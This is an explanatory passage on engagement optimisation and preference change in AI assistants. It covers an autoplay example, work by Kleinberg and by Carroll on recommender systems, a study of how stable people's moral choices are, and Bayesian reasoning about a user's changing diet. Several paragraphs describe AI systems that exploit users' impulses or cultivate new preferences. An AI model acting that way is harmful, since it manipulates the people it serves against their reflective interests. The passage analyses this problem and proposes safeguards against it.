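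Suppose a woman watches videos for 20 minutes a day and, on reflection, values that time at 10. The platform tests two changes. Better videos would lead her to watch for 30 minutes and raise the value to 14. Autoplay would keep her watching for 50 minutes, but she would regret the extra half hour, and the value would fall to 4. A platform that treats viewing time as a sign of benefit will choose autoplay, despite the harm to her, because it increases viewing time more.

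Kleinberg and colleagues show that whether users benefit from using a platform more depends on how the platform increases their use. In their model, users can have long sessions and get very little out of them. Engagement can also rise steadily with each change to the platform, making each change look like an improvement, until users suddenly quit altogether.

The argument matters for AI assistants because good intentions are not enough to avoid the problem. OpenAI has committed to optimising responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That rules out an obvious bad motive, but someone must still decide which time is beneficial, and Alice might judge the same late-night conversation differently at midnight and at breakfast. If the developer learns mainly from how long people talk or which replies they like at the time, her midnight judgment will carry more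 weight.

Carroll and colleagues describe recommender systems trained by trial and error in similar terms. These systems usually count each click when it happens, which amounts to real-time reward. They can exploit existing impulses, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and if they plan ahead, they can also gain by cultivating new ones. Surveys that ask users the next day whether they were glad of the time they spent would help with the first problem, but less with the second, because the system may already have changed the person answering.

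### Telling a changed preference from noise

An assistant that remembers its user for years has to distinguish real changes in her preferences from answers that vary for no particular reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked more than 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices over three to five sessions. On average, people gave a different answer to the same question about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. Simple models that predicted their choices were less accurate for people whose answers were less stable, and became less accurate as time passed.

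Figures of that size could arise even if nobody's values changed. If a person with fixed views gives the wrong answer by accident with probability e, two of her answers to the same question will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). An error rate of 3 per cent would make about 6 per cent of answers differ, and a rate of 11 per cent would make about 20 per cent differ. But Keswani and colleagues found that the considerations that best explained some people's choices shifted considerably between sessions, which is harder to attribute to carelessness. An assistant that learned from the first session would be out of date for the people whose considerations shifted, and one that always followed the latest session would copy everyone else's mistakes.

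Repetition helps an assistant tell a lasting change in taste from a one-off choice. Suppose Alice normally picks a salad nine times out of ten, and her assistant thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her tastes have changed and she now picks a burger nine times out of ten. After one burger, the chance that her tastes have changed rises to about 32 per cent. After three in a row, it is about 97 per cent. The assistant should hardly react to the first burger, but by the third it should stop assuming that she wants salad.

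The calculation leaves out the most important explanation in her case, which is that she still wants to eat well but gives in every evening. That would make three burgers in a row just as likely as a change of values would. The assistant can use repetition to rule out chance, but not to tell a change of values from a regular temptation. To tell them apart, it needs to know what she wants at other times of day and whether she still chooses salad when she orders for the following week.

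*Constructive Alignment* raises the possibility that the assistant caused the change in Alice's wishes, even if the change lasts and she endorses it at breakfast. An assistant that has spent a year reassuring her about her diet is poorly placed to judge whether her new views are her own. It could keep a dated record, in her words, of why she asked for the ban and what she thought would justify ending it. She could then compare those reasons with her current ones, and her sister or her doctor could look at both without relying on the assistant's account of how she changed her mind.
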